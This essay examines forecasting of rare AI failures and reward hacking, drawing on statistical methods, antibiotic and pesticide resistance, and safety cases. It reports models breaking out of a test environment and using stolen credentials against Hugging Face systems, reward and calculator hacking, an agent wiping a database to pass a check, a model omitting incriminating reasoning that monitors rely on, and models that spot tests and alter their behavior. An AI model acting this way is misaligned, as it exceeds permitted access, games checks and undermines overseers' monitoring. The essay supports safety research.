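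Later that month, Sol and a more capable unreleased model attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported that OpenAI had given the models a hacking challenge as a test. They broke out of the test environment and used stolen credentials to enter part of Hugging Face's production systems, where they expected to find the answers. The forecast correctly predicted that Sol would overstep more often, but it did not predict this attack, since a sample of ordinary coding sessions is unlikely to include a hacking challenge.

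Outside researchers have a harder time predicting failure rates for agents, because the public data are mostly short chats. Across all the behaviors Sheahan and Carroll tracked with WildChat, 95% of their estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Their errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviors most closely tied to agents than for the rest.

### Extrapolating to rare failures

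OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A popular model writes so many replies that much rarer failures still matter. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found a way to estimate the risk of some of these failures from a few hundred queries.

Most queries that don't produce a bad answer would eventually produce one if repeated often enough. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query produces a bad answer its elicitation probability. For a fixed answer, they can calculate this probability from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive token, so they can measure a one-in-a-million chance without drawing a million samples.

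A few queries usually have much higher elicitation probabilities than the rest, and a larger deployment will include more extreme ones. To predict how extreme, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. They then use a result from the statistics of extremes. The largest of many independent values tends to follow one of three standard distributions, and if it is the one called the Gumbel, the score of the top query in n rises in a straight line with log n. In terms of the probability itself,

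−log p(n) ≈ A n^(−s)

where p(n) is the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues estimate the constants A and s by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test set.

Suppose the highest elicitation probability is one in a million among 100 queries and one in 10,000 among 1,000 queries. Then −log p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, so a tenfold increase in queries multiplies it by two thirds. The forecast assumes that each further tenfold increase will do the same.

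| One query in | −log p | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 6.5% |

A developer who sent each of 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no failures. But in a deployment with 100,000 queries, she should expect to receive one that causes a failure about 1.7% of the time, or once in 60 tries. The forecast is sensitive to small measurement errors. If the riskiest of the 1,000 queries had a failure probability of 0.003% instead of 0.01%, the forecast for the riskiest of the 100,000 would drop from 1.7% to 0.27%.

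Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a language model write 100,000 queries for each. From test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Increasing the test set from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the average error from 2.0 to 1.3 orders of magnitude.

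Underestimates are the more dangerous errors because they make a model look safer than it is. The method, which fits a line to the highest ten scores, underestimated the true value in 34% of cases. A simpler alternative, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, underestimated it in 72%. Most of those scores come from ordinary queries, which provide little information about the extreme ones.

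The developer may care more about the chance that any reply will contain the behavior than about the single worst query. To estimate that chance, she needs the elicitation probabilities of all the queries, because small risks add up. If 100,000 queries each have a 1-in-100,000 chance of producing the behavior, the chance that at least one does so is 63%.

Most of these tests used the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would work more than half the time. They also had some success forecasting how often unusual instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions.

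The method could also measure patterns too rare to show up in an audit like the one by Lyu and colleagues. If the pattern is a fixed string, such as a lone opening brace, the developer can calculate its probability for each prompt without waiting for it to appear. She would then know how rare it is in the current policy, but training could quickly make it more common.

The main assumption is that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the distributions differ. People trying to misuse a model will change their queries when the first ones fail, and the worst query they find could be far worse than any fitted line predicts. The tests also extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion would take six. Since someone has to specify the behavior before measuring its probability,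 the method can't be used for failures that nobody has thought of.

### The chance that the next failure is new

A developer can estimate how often new kinds of failure will appear without knowing what they are. Suppose her team has sorted 10,000 incidents into kinds, and 30 kinds have occurred exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate divides the number of kinds seen once by the total number of incidents, so the chance that the next incident is of a new kind is about 30/10,000, or 0.3%. Ecologists use the same estimate for the chance that the next animal they catch belongs to a species they haven't seen.

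To see why it works, let pᵢ be the chance that an incident is of kind i. The next incident is a new one of kind i if that kind is missing from the first n incidents and then appears. Adding up over all kinds, the chance of something new is

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

Kind i occurs exactly once in n + 1 incidents with probability (n + 1)pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, because the single occurrence can fall in any of n + 1 places. Adding these probabilities over all kinds gives the expected number of kinds that occur once, which is n + 1 times the chance of something new. With thousands of incidents, the difference between n and n + 1 hardly matters, so she can estimate that chance by dividing the number of kinds seen once by the number of incidents.

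She doesn't need to know how many kinds of exploit exist or how common they are. In the earlier example, there were 1,000 exploits, and their individual chances of being found in a run were spread evenly between 0 and 10%. After 100 runs, about 99 of them would have turned up in exactly one run. Dividing 99 by the number of runs gives a forecast of 0.99 new exploits in the next run, and the true average is 0.97.

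The same arithmetic applies to Rajan's three searches for software problems with weak tests. Six vulnerable problems turned up in only one search, so a fourth search should find about two more. Three searches are too few for a precise estimate, but the calculation shows that a fourth would probably be worth running.

A similar estimate is useful in fuzzing, where testers feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see what breaks. If 20 parts of the program have each been reached exactly once in a million random inputs, the chance that the next input reaches a new part is about 20 in a million. Testers can use this estimate to decide when to stop. It becomes less reliable if the fuzzer concentrates on variations of inputs that reached new parts, because later inputs then come from a different distribution than earlier ones.

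The 0.3% in the first example is a share of incidents, not of replies. If one reply in 1,000 is an incident, about 3 replies in a million will be failures of a kind that nobody has seen. Ten million replies would contain about 30 such failures, some possibly of the same kind. The estimate doesn't measure how serious these failures will be. It also depends on how finely the team sorts incidents into kinds. Splitting "lying about tools" into 50 narrower kinds would probably create more kinds with a single occurrence, which would raise the estimate even though the model hadn't changed.

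### What zero failures can show

If a test finds no failures in n independent trials, the failure rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

Sheahan and Carroll apply this reasoning to their 100,000 conversations, where a failure with a true rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once. The same rule gives the 6% limit for Thaman's 50 clean runs and Lyu and colleagues' limit of 0.19 rewards per step (3/4,000 of the 256 responses in each step).

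A failure rate at this bound, 0.003%, would still mean 30,000 failures in a deployment that produces a billion replies. A developer would need 30 million replies without a failure to show that it occurs less than once in ten million replies.

A clean record also applies only to the situation tested. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's model of September 2026, faced extremely hard hacking tasks with easier but forbidden targets planted nearby. It never attacked those targets, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so 55% of the time. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions against concluding from this result that the model would respect every limit in real use. More trials of the same task would lower the upper bound on the failure rate for that task but provide almost no information about others.

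Williams and colleagues adapted the idea to unlisted failures. Before examining the GPT-5.4 data, they predicted that no new kind of misaligned behavior would occur in ChatGPT above a certain rate. They assumed that their audit would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times in the sample, and that at most ten new kinds existed. To be 95% sure of catching all of them, they needed each to have at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. With about 700,000 conversations, this holds for kinds with a rate of at least 0.00286%, or about 20 expected occurrences.

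The audit found no new kinds of failure. The resulting bound is almost seven times as high as the rule of three would give for the same sample, because an audit needs more than one example to recognize something unfamiliar and because the bound has to cover ten kinds at once. It is probably more realistic than the rule of three. But little evidence supports the assumption that ten occurrences are always enough for an audit to recognize a new kind. The only new kind the researchers know of in these releases, calculator hacking, was far more common than that.

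### When the model or the detector changes the odds

Both the Good–Turing estimate and the rule of three assume that future cases come from the same process as past ones. A new model breaks that assumption. An estimate based on GPT-5's incidents might have been accurate for GPT-5's next incident, but it would not have accounted for a habit that GPT-5.1 picked up in later training.

The developer can partly fix this by applying the formulas to the new model's replies to old conversations instead of the old model's logs. The same fix doesn't work for a policy still in training, because one exploit can replace another during a run, as Lyu and colleagues saw. A count of kinds describes the policy only at the checkpoint where it was taken, and a pattern that was too rare to be counted can become the most common one within a few updates.

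If a detector catches only a share r of the failures of some kind, finding none in n trials bounds their rate at about 3/(rn). Catching half of them instead of all doubles the bound, which a developer can offset with a larger sample. If the detector catches none, no sample is large enough, and the Good–Turing estimate fails without warning because that kind of failure never enters the count.

OpenAI has tried to measure r for unlisted kinds. Its monitor for coding agents follows written descriptions of known misbehavior and rates each case from 0 to 4 for severity. The company took real cases, removed the description of the relevant kind from the monitor's instructions, and ran the monitor again. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the monitor still gave 95% of the severity-3 cases a rating of at least 2. It rated fewer than half of them 3 or higher, and human reviewers mainly read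 cases with those ratings.

The value of r depends on which flagged cases people follow up on. It is about 0.95 if they check every case rated 2, and below 0.5 if they read only cases with higher ratings. Both figures may be too optimistic for new kinds of failure, because the experiment could only use cases that people had already recognized as misbehavior, and kinds that nobody has noticed are likely to be harder to spot.

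The value of r can also fall from one model to the next. Many of OpenAI's detectors rely on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning. If the detectors therefore catch a smaller share of Astra's failures, the same number of clean sessions supports a weaker bound for Astra than for Sol.

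## What forecasts of antibiotic and pesticide resistance get right and wrong

Biologists have tried for decades to forecast resistance to antibiotics and pesticides, and some of their forecasts are old enough to check. Resistance spreads when a drug or pesticide kills the susceptible members of a population and the resistant ones multiply in their place. An epidemiologist might forecast what share of infections will be resistant in ten years, which is like forecasting the total amount of reward hacking. A geneticist might forecast which mutation the resistant bacteria will carry, which is like forecasting which exploit will appear.

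### How fast resistance takes over

The simplest model of selection leaves out how resistance works. Suppose that while a drug is in use, resistant bacteria leave 1 + s descendants for every one that susceptible bacteria leave. The odds of resistant to susceptible bacteria then multiply by 1 + s each generation:

odds after t generations = starting odds × (1 + s)^t

Half the population is resistant when the odds reach 1, which takes log(1/starting odds) / log(1 + s) generations. The table lists the number of generations for several values of s.

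| Starting frequency | s = 0.25 | s = 0.5 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 62 | 34 | 20 |
| 1 in 100 million | 83 | 45 | 27 |

When the selection coefficient s is 0.5, a forecaster who is wrong about the starting frequency by a factor of 100 misdates the takeover by only 11 generations. Assuming that s is 0.5 when it is really 0.25 causes a larger error of 28 generations, because the takeover takes 62 generations instead of 34. A forecaster who knows s can date the takeover without knowing which gene is responsible.

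Estimating s by observing the population is hard. If one bacterium in a million is resistant at first and s = 0.5, resistant bacteria stay below 1% of the population for the first 22 generations, so small surveys would usually miss them. They then go from 1% to half in about 11 generations. The value of s also depends on how much of the drug people use, and it can turn negative when they stop, because resistance often slows growth when the drug is absent.

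### Refuges for insects

Since 1996, farmers have grown crops that produce insect-killing proteins from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt). The plants produce these proteins all season, which puts insects under strong selection for resistance. *Extended Sentinel Monitoring of Helicoverpa zea Resistance to Cry and Vip3Aa Toxins* explains that the US Environmental Protection Agency therefore requires a company to have a plan for managing resistance before it can sell a Bt crop. A good plan combines a high dose of toxin with refuges, which are areas of ordinary plants where susceptible insects survive.

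Refuges work because insects carry two copies of each gene. When resistance is recessive, an insect needs two resistant copies to survive on the crop. If one copy in 1,000 confers resistance, about one insect in 500 has a single resistant copy, and only one in a million has two. The survivors mostly mate with susceptible insects from the refuge, so their offspring have only one resistant copy and die on the crop.

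For example, suppose that 10% of the land is refuge and that the crop kills all susceptible insects but none with two resistant copies. If resistance is recessive, resistant copies take about 118 generations to go from one in 1,000 to half of all copies. If insects with one copy survive on the crop at 26% of the rate of those with two, the same increase takes only six generations. The 26% figure is realistic, since Carrière and Tabashnik (2023) used it in *Fitness Costs and Incomplete Resistance Associated with Delayed Evolution of Practical Resistance* to represent the corn earworm on one type of Bt cotton.

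Field records broadly agree with this theory. Carrière and Tabashnik cite a review of single-toxin crops. Resistance was recessive in six of the nine cases where resistant insects stayed below 1%, and nonrecessive in all five cases of practical resistance, meaning resistance that made the crop less effective in the field.

Carrière and Tabashnik then examined two other traits that should slow the evolution of resistance. The first is a fitness cost, which is how much worse resistant insects do than susceptible ones when there is no toxin. It averaged 14% in cases with practical resistance and 30% in cases without, but this difference was borderline (p = 0.054) even after excluding one species whose costs earlier studies had probably underestimated. The second is incomplete resistance, which means that resistant insects survive less well on Bt crops than on ordinary crops. Their survival on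 Bt crops was 76% of their survival on ordinary crops in cases with practical resistance and 43% in cases without. In the recessive example above, a fitness cost of 30% and a survival ratio of 43% would increase the time to resistance from 118 generations to more than 400.

An entomologist can use these traits to predict which pests are likely to become resistant to a crop first, but it is harder to predict how long the crop will stay effective in a given country. *Molecular Genetic Basis of Lab- and Field-Selected Bt Resistance in Pink Bollworm* (Fabrick, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes how outcomes for this cotton pest differed between three countries. The United States eradicated it with Bt cotton, releases of sterile moths and other methods. In China, Bt cotton has controlled it for more than 20 years. In India, it became resistant to Bt cotton. Worldwide, documented cases of practical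 resistance to Bt crops grew from 3 in 2005 to 26 in 2020, according to *Benefits, concerns, and sustainable alternatives to genetically modified crops*.

### Ten million deaths a year

The most quoted forecast about antibiotic resistance, from a 2014 review for the British government, is that drug-resistant infections could kill 10 million people a year by 2050. In *Will 10 Million People Die a Year due to Antimicrobial Resistance*, de Kraker, Stewardson and Harbarth (2016) traced the number to a scenario in which resistance jumps by 40 percentage points and then stays level, while the number of infections doubles. They found no data to support the scenario, and the review gave no confidence interval.

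The starting figures were also unreliable. The review used estimates of bloodstream infections to calculate how many resistant infections occurred elsewhere in the body. According to de Kraker and colleagues, the ratios it used came from two hospital studies, one with 12 bloodstream infections of the relevant kind and the other with four.

A later forecast is much lower. *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* predicts 1.91 million deaths attributable to resistance in 2050, with a 95% interval of 1.56 to 2.26 million. These are deaths that would not have happened if the same infections had been susceptible to drugs. It also predicts 8.22 million deaths associated with resistance, which would not have happened if the patients had not been infected. The 1.91 million is the better figure to compare with the 2014 review's 10 million, because the review was also meant to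 count only the deaths that resistance added. But the review included HIV and malaria, and the later study covered only bacteria.

Attributable deaths would rise by about 70% between 2022 and 2050, mainly because the population will be larger and older. After adjustment for age, the death rate is forecast to fall from 14.2 to 12.4 per 100,000. The study also breaks down the past change in associated deaths:

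| Cause of change, 1990 to 2019 | Associated deaths per year |
|---|---|
| Population growth | +1,740,000 |
| Older population | +792,000 |
| Lower death rate from sepsis | −3,090,000 |
| Changes in types of infection and bacteria | +46,000 |
| More resistance among those bacteria | +675,000 |
| Net change | +163,000 |

Someone who forecast in 1990 that total deaths would hardly change would have been almost right, even without knowing that resistance would add 675,000 deaths. Conversely, a good model of resistance could forecast deaths poorly if hospitals got better or worse at treating sepsis than expected.

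### National resistance rates

A forecast of the share of infections that are resistant is a more direct test. Colson, Megiddo and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance*, checked an earlier projection of *E. coli* resistance to fluoroquinolones, a family of antibiotics that includes ciprofloxacin. The projection used data from 2001 to 2007 to forecast resistance up to 2013. The actual share in 2013 was below the forecast in 17 of 18 European countries, and below the 95% interval in 11. If the intervals had been accurate, we would expect fewer than one of the 18 countries to fall below them.

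The projection assumed that each country would keep using antibiotics at the same rate. Colson and colleagues point out that doctors may prescribe a drug less once resistance to it rises, which slows the rise. They don't show that this caused the projection's errors, but such responses are a problem for anyone who extends a trend that people are trying to change.

The choice of statistical model can also change a forecast greatly. In Italy, the share of *Klebsiella pneumoniae* resistant to carbapenems, which doctors often keep as a last resort, rose from 1.3% in 2009 to 26.7% in 2011. Colson and colleagues fitted several standard models to data up to 2015 and forecast the share in 2026. A model that continued the trend gave a 90% interval of 98.7% to 99.9%, while one without a trend gave 1% to 99%. The first interval is narrow because the share can't exceed 100%, so the possible values bunch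 together as the trend nears that limit.

Colson and colleagues also interviewed experts in four countries. The Italian experts thought that better infection control would probably stabilize or reduce the share of infections that are resistant. According to the latest figures from ECDC, the European Union's disease control agency, the incidence of these resistant bloodstream infections in Italy rose by 10% between 2019 and 2024. These figures can't directly show who was right, because they count resistant infections and don't measure their share of all infections.

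Libnanews' *Antibioresistance* (2026) reports that, across the EU, the incidence of carbapenem-resistant *Klebsiella* bloodstream infections rose by 72% between 2019 and 2025. Bloodstream infections with methicillin-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus* (MRSA) fell by 19%, although they have risen again in the past two years. Antibiotic use fell by 5% over the same period, so a forecaster who looked only at total use would have missed the rise in resistant *Klebsiella* infections.

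Experts in all four countries had expected MRSA control to keep working, and those outside Italy had expected carbapenem resistance in *Klebsiella* to increase. But they were often poor judges of their own uncertainty. Colson and colleagues asked them ten questions with known answers and tested whether the correct answers fell within the experts' ranges as often as they should. Two experts in Britain passed, as did one in France and one in Italy, but none in Spain did.

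Average resistance is much steadier than the separate rates that make it up, and a doctor choosing a drug needs to know the separate rates. Hashiguchi, Ait Ouakrim and colleagues (2019), in *Resistance proportions for eight priority antibiotic-bacterium combinations*, forecast that average resistance in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, would go from 17% in 2015 to 18% in 2030. The average rose in only 64% of their simulations, so even the direction was uncertain. Yet across the 52 countries they studied, the share of *E. coli* resistant to one major class of antibiotics nearly tripled between 2005 and 2015, while the share of *S. aureus* resistant to methicillin fell by 11%.

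Missing data make all of these forecasts harder to produce and check. Hashiguchi and colleagues had to fill in about 53% of their resistance figures statistically. In 2023, 48% of countries sent no resistance data to the World Health Organization's surveillance system, according to *Top 10 Public Health Challenges in 2025*.

### Predicting the mutation

Geneticists can sometimes make much more confident forecasts. Fluoroquinolones act on DNA gyrase, an enzyme that bacteria need to copy their DNA. Scribner, Santos-Lopez and colleagues (2020) write in *Parallel Evolution of Tobramycin Resistance across Species and Environments* that we can be confident that high doses of these drugs will select for changes at position 83 or 87 of the enzyme's A subunit, even in different species.

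Charlebois (2023) argues in *Quantitative systems-based prediction of antimicrobial resistance evolution* that growth rates and whole populations are generally easier to predict than individual mutations, because many different mutations can have the same effect on growth. The opposite happened with fluoroquinolones. Geneticists could name the likely mutations, but the forecast of national resistance was too high almost everywhere. The national forecast was harder to make because epidemiologists also had to predict how often doctors would prescribe the drug, while geneticists only had to predict what would happen if bacteria met a high dose.

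Charlebois distinguishes predictability from repeatability. A draw from a shuffled deck is predictable in the sense that we know the probability of each card, but it is not repeatable, because a second draw will probably give a different card. One measure of repeatability is the entropy of the outcomes, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of outcome i. Entropy is lower, and repeatability higher, when the probability is concentrated on a few outcomes.

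The entropy can be low even when there are many options, as with resistance to the antibiotic tobramycin. Earlier experiments had found that mutations in as many as 135 genes could make bacteria slightly resistant to it. If all were equally likely, the entropy would be 7.1 bits. Scribner and colleagues exposed 20 populations of two distantly related species to the drug for 12 days and doubled the dose every three days. Mutations in two genes, *fusA1* and *ptsP*, were common in both species. Two equally likely genes would give an entropy of one bit.

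The large populations made the outcome more repeatable. Each produced at least a million mutations a day, so nearly every possible mutation occurred, often more than once, and the most useful ones could spread. In a small population, the result would have depended more on which useful mutation occurred first.

Scribner and colleagues could identify the likely genes because they ran the experiment many times, even though they did not know how mutations in either gene protect the bacteria. The environment also affected which mutations appeared. *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* growing in biofilms, which are layers of bacteria attached to a surface, often had mutations in genes that help build its outer membrane. Mutations in those genes appeared in only one of the free-floating populations exposed to the drug.

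An even more repeatable case comes from HIV. *Towards evolutionary predictions* (Wortel, Agashe et al., 2022) describes 20 patients who took a single antiviral drug. In 19 of them, the same mutation took over within three months, so both the mutation and its timing were predictable. The review calls this case exceptional.

### Predicting from a list of genes

Simulations can compare many possible mutations without growing any bacteria. In *Forecasting Multitrait Resistance Evolution under Antibiotic Stress*, Roy, Libby and Lind (2026) modeled how *P. aeruginosa* controls four pumps that expel antibiotics. They did not know how strongly the genes involved influence one another, so they found 25 sets of strengths that produced realistic pump levels and simulated 25 evolutionary paths from each. A mutation spread if it helped the bacteria expel the drug without making them produce too much protein.

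The results depended on how many pumps could remove the drug. Only one pump removes meropenem and only one removes tobramycin, so the simulated bacteria had few ways to become resistant to either. In every simulation with tobramycin, the bacteria lost *mexZ*, a gene that limits production of the pump that removes the drug. Three pumps remove ciprofloxacin, and resistance to it arose through many mutations.

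Roy and colleagues modeled only the pumps and the genes that control them, not gyrase, so their findings don't conflict with the gyrase mutations that reliably arise under fluoroquinolones such as ciprofloxacin. They also left out *fusA1* and *ptsP*, the most important genes when Scribner and colleagues evolved the same species under tobramycin. The simulations agree well with earlier observations of pump genes, but they can't give the probability that resistance will arise some other way.

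Researchers can test nearly every possible single mutation in a gene. In *Prediction of Antibiotic Resistance Evolution by Growth Measurement of All Proximal Mutants*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2022) studied a gene for an enzyme that breaks down the antibiotic cefotaxime. Some mutations let the enzyme also break down a related drug, ceftazidime. The active enzyme's gene has 789 bases, and each can change to three others, so there are 2,367 possible single mutations. The researchers measured how 2,165 of these affected growth under each drug, along with about 21,000 variants, most with several mutations.

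Some single mutations at one position in the enzyme increased relative growth under ceftazidime more than 4,700-fold. Under cefotaxime, the largest increase from any single mutation was 19-fold, probably because the enzyme had already adapted to that drug. The mutations that increased growth most were also overrepresented in bacteria from patients. This is encouraging, but many of those clinical variants were already known, so this is a weaker test than forecasting variants that had not yet appeared.

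The same gene has about 2.8 million possible double mutants and about 600 trillion possible variants with five mutations, so Feng and colleagues trained a neural network on their measurements to predict the rest. Variants with one to five mutations that it classified as resistant were also more common in patients than expected by chance.

### Resistance from unexpected sources

Even a complete catalog of one gene's mutations would miss resistance that comes from another gene. Colistin is an old antibiotic that doctors use when others fail. Until 2015, the known forms of colistin resistance came from mutations in a bacterium's own chromosome. Researchers in China then reported finding a colistin resistance gene, *mcr-1*, in bacteria from pigs, meat and patients. The gene was on a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another, even between species.

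An experiment like the one by Scribner and colleagues could not have revealed *mcr-1*, however often they repeated it, because each culture started with a single strain and the bacteria could only mutate the genes they already had. Anyone who used the old chromosomal mutations to forecast the spread of colistin resistance would also have gotten the rate wrong, because a plasmid can carry resistance into bacteria that have never had a useful mutation.

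Resistance can also arise without the drug. *Predicting the evolution of antibiotic resistance* (Schenk and de Visser, 2013) discusses an experiment in which 114 populations of *E. coli* adapted to 42.2°C for 2,000 generations. None encountered antibiotics, but 13 became resistant to rifampicin. In 12 of the 13, the mutation was at the same position in the gene for the enzyme that rifampicin targets. Mutations there raised growth at high temperature by about 20%, and drug resistance was a side effect.

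Geneticists generally expected rifampicin resistance to be a disadvantage without the drug, so a forecast based on antibiotic use would have put the risk near zero. The outcome looked quite repeatable once someone ran the experiment. The surprise came from failing to consider heat as a cause of resistance.

### How reward exploits compare

A pattern in a policy's responses spreads when the judge accepts it more often than the average response, much as a bacterial strain spreads when it grows faster than average. But these two kinds of selection differ in ways that affect what a developer can learn from the history of resistance.

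Bacteria and AI policies differ first in where their new variants come from. Bacteria get theirs from copying errors and from genes that other bacteria pass on. Copying errors arise whether or not they are useful, and there are enormous numbers of them. Policies get theirs from sampling, which reflects their earlier training, and a run may include only tens of thousands of responses. Chance therefore matters more than in a large bacterial culture, since a run can easily end before a rare exploit appears. Training also changes the supply of variants quickly. A policy that learns to hack one problem may then try the same hack on others, whereas a new mutation in a bacterial chromosome normally reaches only that cell's descendants.

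Geneticists also have an easier time listing the possibilities. They can list all 2,367 single mutations of a gene. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write 2.5 billion different two-token answers, and most exploits are much longer. Many of these strings use the same trick and could be grouped to shorten the list, but someone has to notice the trick first. Even in bacteria, the complete list covers only one gene. A developer's list of known ways to fool a judge has the same limit as Roy and colleagues' list of pump genes.

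Developers can measure selection more easily than epidemiologists, who can't control prescriptions and often don't know how many infections are resistant. A developer chooses the reward, the training problems and the length of the run, and can test the judge before training. This is closer to the position of Scribner and colleagues, who set the dose themselves, than to that of someone forecasting resistance across Europe. It may be one reason forecasts of gold reward have often worked better than forecasts of national resistance, although the reward experiments also covered much shorter periods and simpler settings.

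She loses much of this advantage if she keeps changing the setup. A new judge or a patched test changes which behavior earns reward, much as new prescribing habits change which bacteria survive. Forecasts can also become inaccurate as the policy changes, as they did for the edited reward models. Biologists' forecasts have similar limits. Wortel and colleagues say that forecasts of which influenza strains will be common are useful for up to about a year.

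Past cases are good evidence when the target stays the same. Many kinds of bacteria have a similar gyrase, so a resistance mutation in one species is a useful guide to others. Reward models have no part as stable as gyrase. Developers replace their training data and base models, and correcting one bias can create the opposite bias, as Fein and colleagues found with answer length. Policies trained on similar text may still share habits, which would help forecasters. Even in bacteria, past cases are an imperfect guide. According to You, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Multifaceted Toolkit for Antibacterial Drug Discovery against Resistance*, models that predict resistance from genomes may do worse on strains from unfamiliar places or lineages.

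The largest difference between bacteria and an AI is that bacteria can't plan. Suppose resistance requires two mutations, A and B. If A is harmful by itself but B is helpful, selection will usually favor B first and then A. Schenk and de Visser explain that such constraints make evolution more predictable because they block many of the paths to resistance. If both mutations are harmful separately, bacteria may have to acquire them almost at the same time. If each occurs once in a billion cell divisions, both would occur in the same division only about once in a billion billion.

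A language model can plan a series of steps that earns reward only when the last one is done. For example, a coding agent might read the test files, look for a command it can override, and write a program that exploits the flaw it finds. Because the agent can complete all these steps in one attempt, training can reinforce the whole series at once. Forecasters therefore can't assume that a model won't find an exploit just because the first steps earn no reward.

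Planning could also make measurements misleading. A sufficiently capable model might recognize a test and change its behavior to pass it, so the measured rate of an exploit would be too low in the tests meant to detect it. Bacteria may behave differently in a flask than in a patient, but not because they recognize the flask as a test. The record of antibiotic and pesticide resistance is therefore of little use for estimating the size of this error. The planners in those cases were people, such as doctors who changed their prescriptions and farmers who planted refuges, and their planning mostly slowed resistance.

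## Which forecasts a safety case can rest on

Forecasts of reward hacking matter most when a developer has to decide whether to start a training run or release a model. In other dangerous industries, companies justify such decisions with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Even an accurate forecast may not support the claim the developer wants to make.

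### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry, which formally introduced them in 1965. A safety case starts with a main claim, such as "this coding agent will not cause unacceptable harm to the company that uses it." The developer breaks this claim into smaller ones until she can support each one directly with evidence, such as test results or a proof. At each step, she gives an argument for why the smaller claims or evidence establish the larger claim.

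Suppose one of the smaller claims is that the agent will cheat in no more than about 2% of its responses, and the evidence is a curve fitted to smaller training runs. The safety case also needs an argument for why the curve applies to the larger run and why a 2% rate is tolerable. This argument is easy to leave out. Feakins and colleagues criticize one published sketch for supporting a claim about cyberattacks with evidence but no argument.

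The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) made safety cases a research priority in 2024. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes the main types of argument. An inability argument is that the model can't cause a given harm, a control argument is that it could but safeguards would stop it, and a trustworthiness argument is that it could but won't. Forecasts of reward hacking are mainly relevant to trustworthiness arguments.

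AISI researchers set out a detailed trustworthiness argument in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025). They imagine an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The company has trained the agent in debates where two systems argue about an answer and a judge rewards the winner. It has to show that the agent has learned to debate well, that good debaters are honest in all but a small share of cases, and that continued training keeps the error rate low during deployment. It also has to show that errors at this rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong argument of this kind.

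Developers have started to write documents of this kind. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, consists largely of numbered claims, including that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that severe, pervasive, unknown misalignment is very unlikely. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star." OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company had introduced safety cases into its own process by November.

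Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety cases mostly concern finished models. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and the final tests are only part of the evidence. By this standard, a forecast made before training is especially valuable, because the developer can still act on it. If she measures exposure and finds that her judge often accepts a lone opening brace, she can replace the judge.

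### Why a failure rate does not limit the damage

Suppose a coding agent writes a million responses. In 2% of them it pads its answer, which does the user one unit of harm, perhaps a few minutes of reading. In ten others it wipes a customer database to make a failing check disappear, which does 100,000 units of harm each time.

| Exploit | Responses | Cost per response | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
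| Padding | 20,000 | 1 | 20,000 |
| Wiped database | 10 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |

The wiped databases raise the failure rate only from 2% to 2.001%, but they raise the total damage about fiftyfold, from 20,000 to 1,020,000 units. A developer who forecast a 2% failure rate would be almost exactly right with or without them.

She couldn't find them by measuring the rate more precisely, either. If each response has an independent 2% chance of padding, the number of padded responses in a million typically varies by about 140, so she couldn't distinguish ten extra failures from chance variation. If she read 10,000 responses chosen at random, she would have a 90% chance of seeing none of the ten.

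The total harm from N responses is N Σ rᵢcᵢ, where rᵢ is the rate of exploit i and cᵢ is the harm it does. A forecast of the overall failure rate gives only Σ rᵢ. To put an upper limit on the total harm, the developer also needs an upper limit on the harm from any single response. Without one, a disaster is possible at any failure rate above zero. If that limit were 10 units, the 20,010 exploits in the example could do at most 200,100 units of harm, whatever they were.

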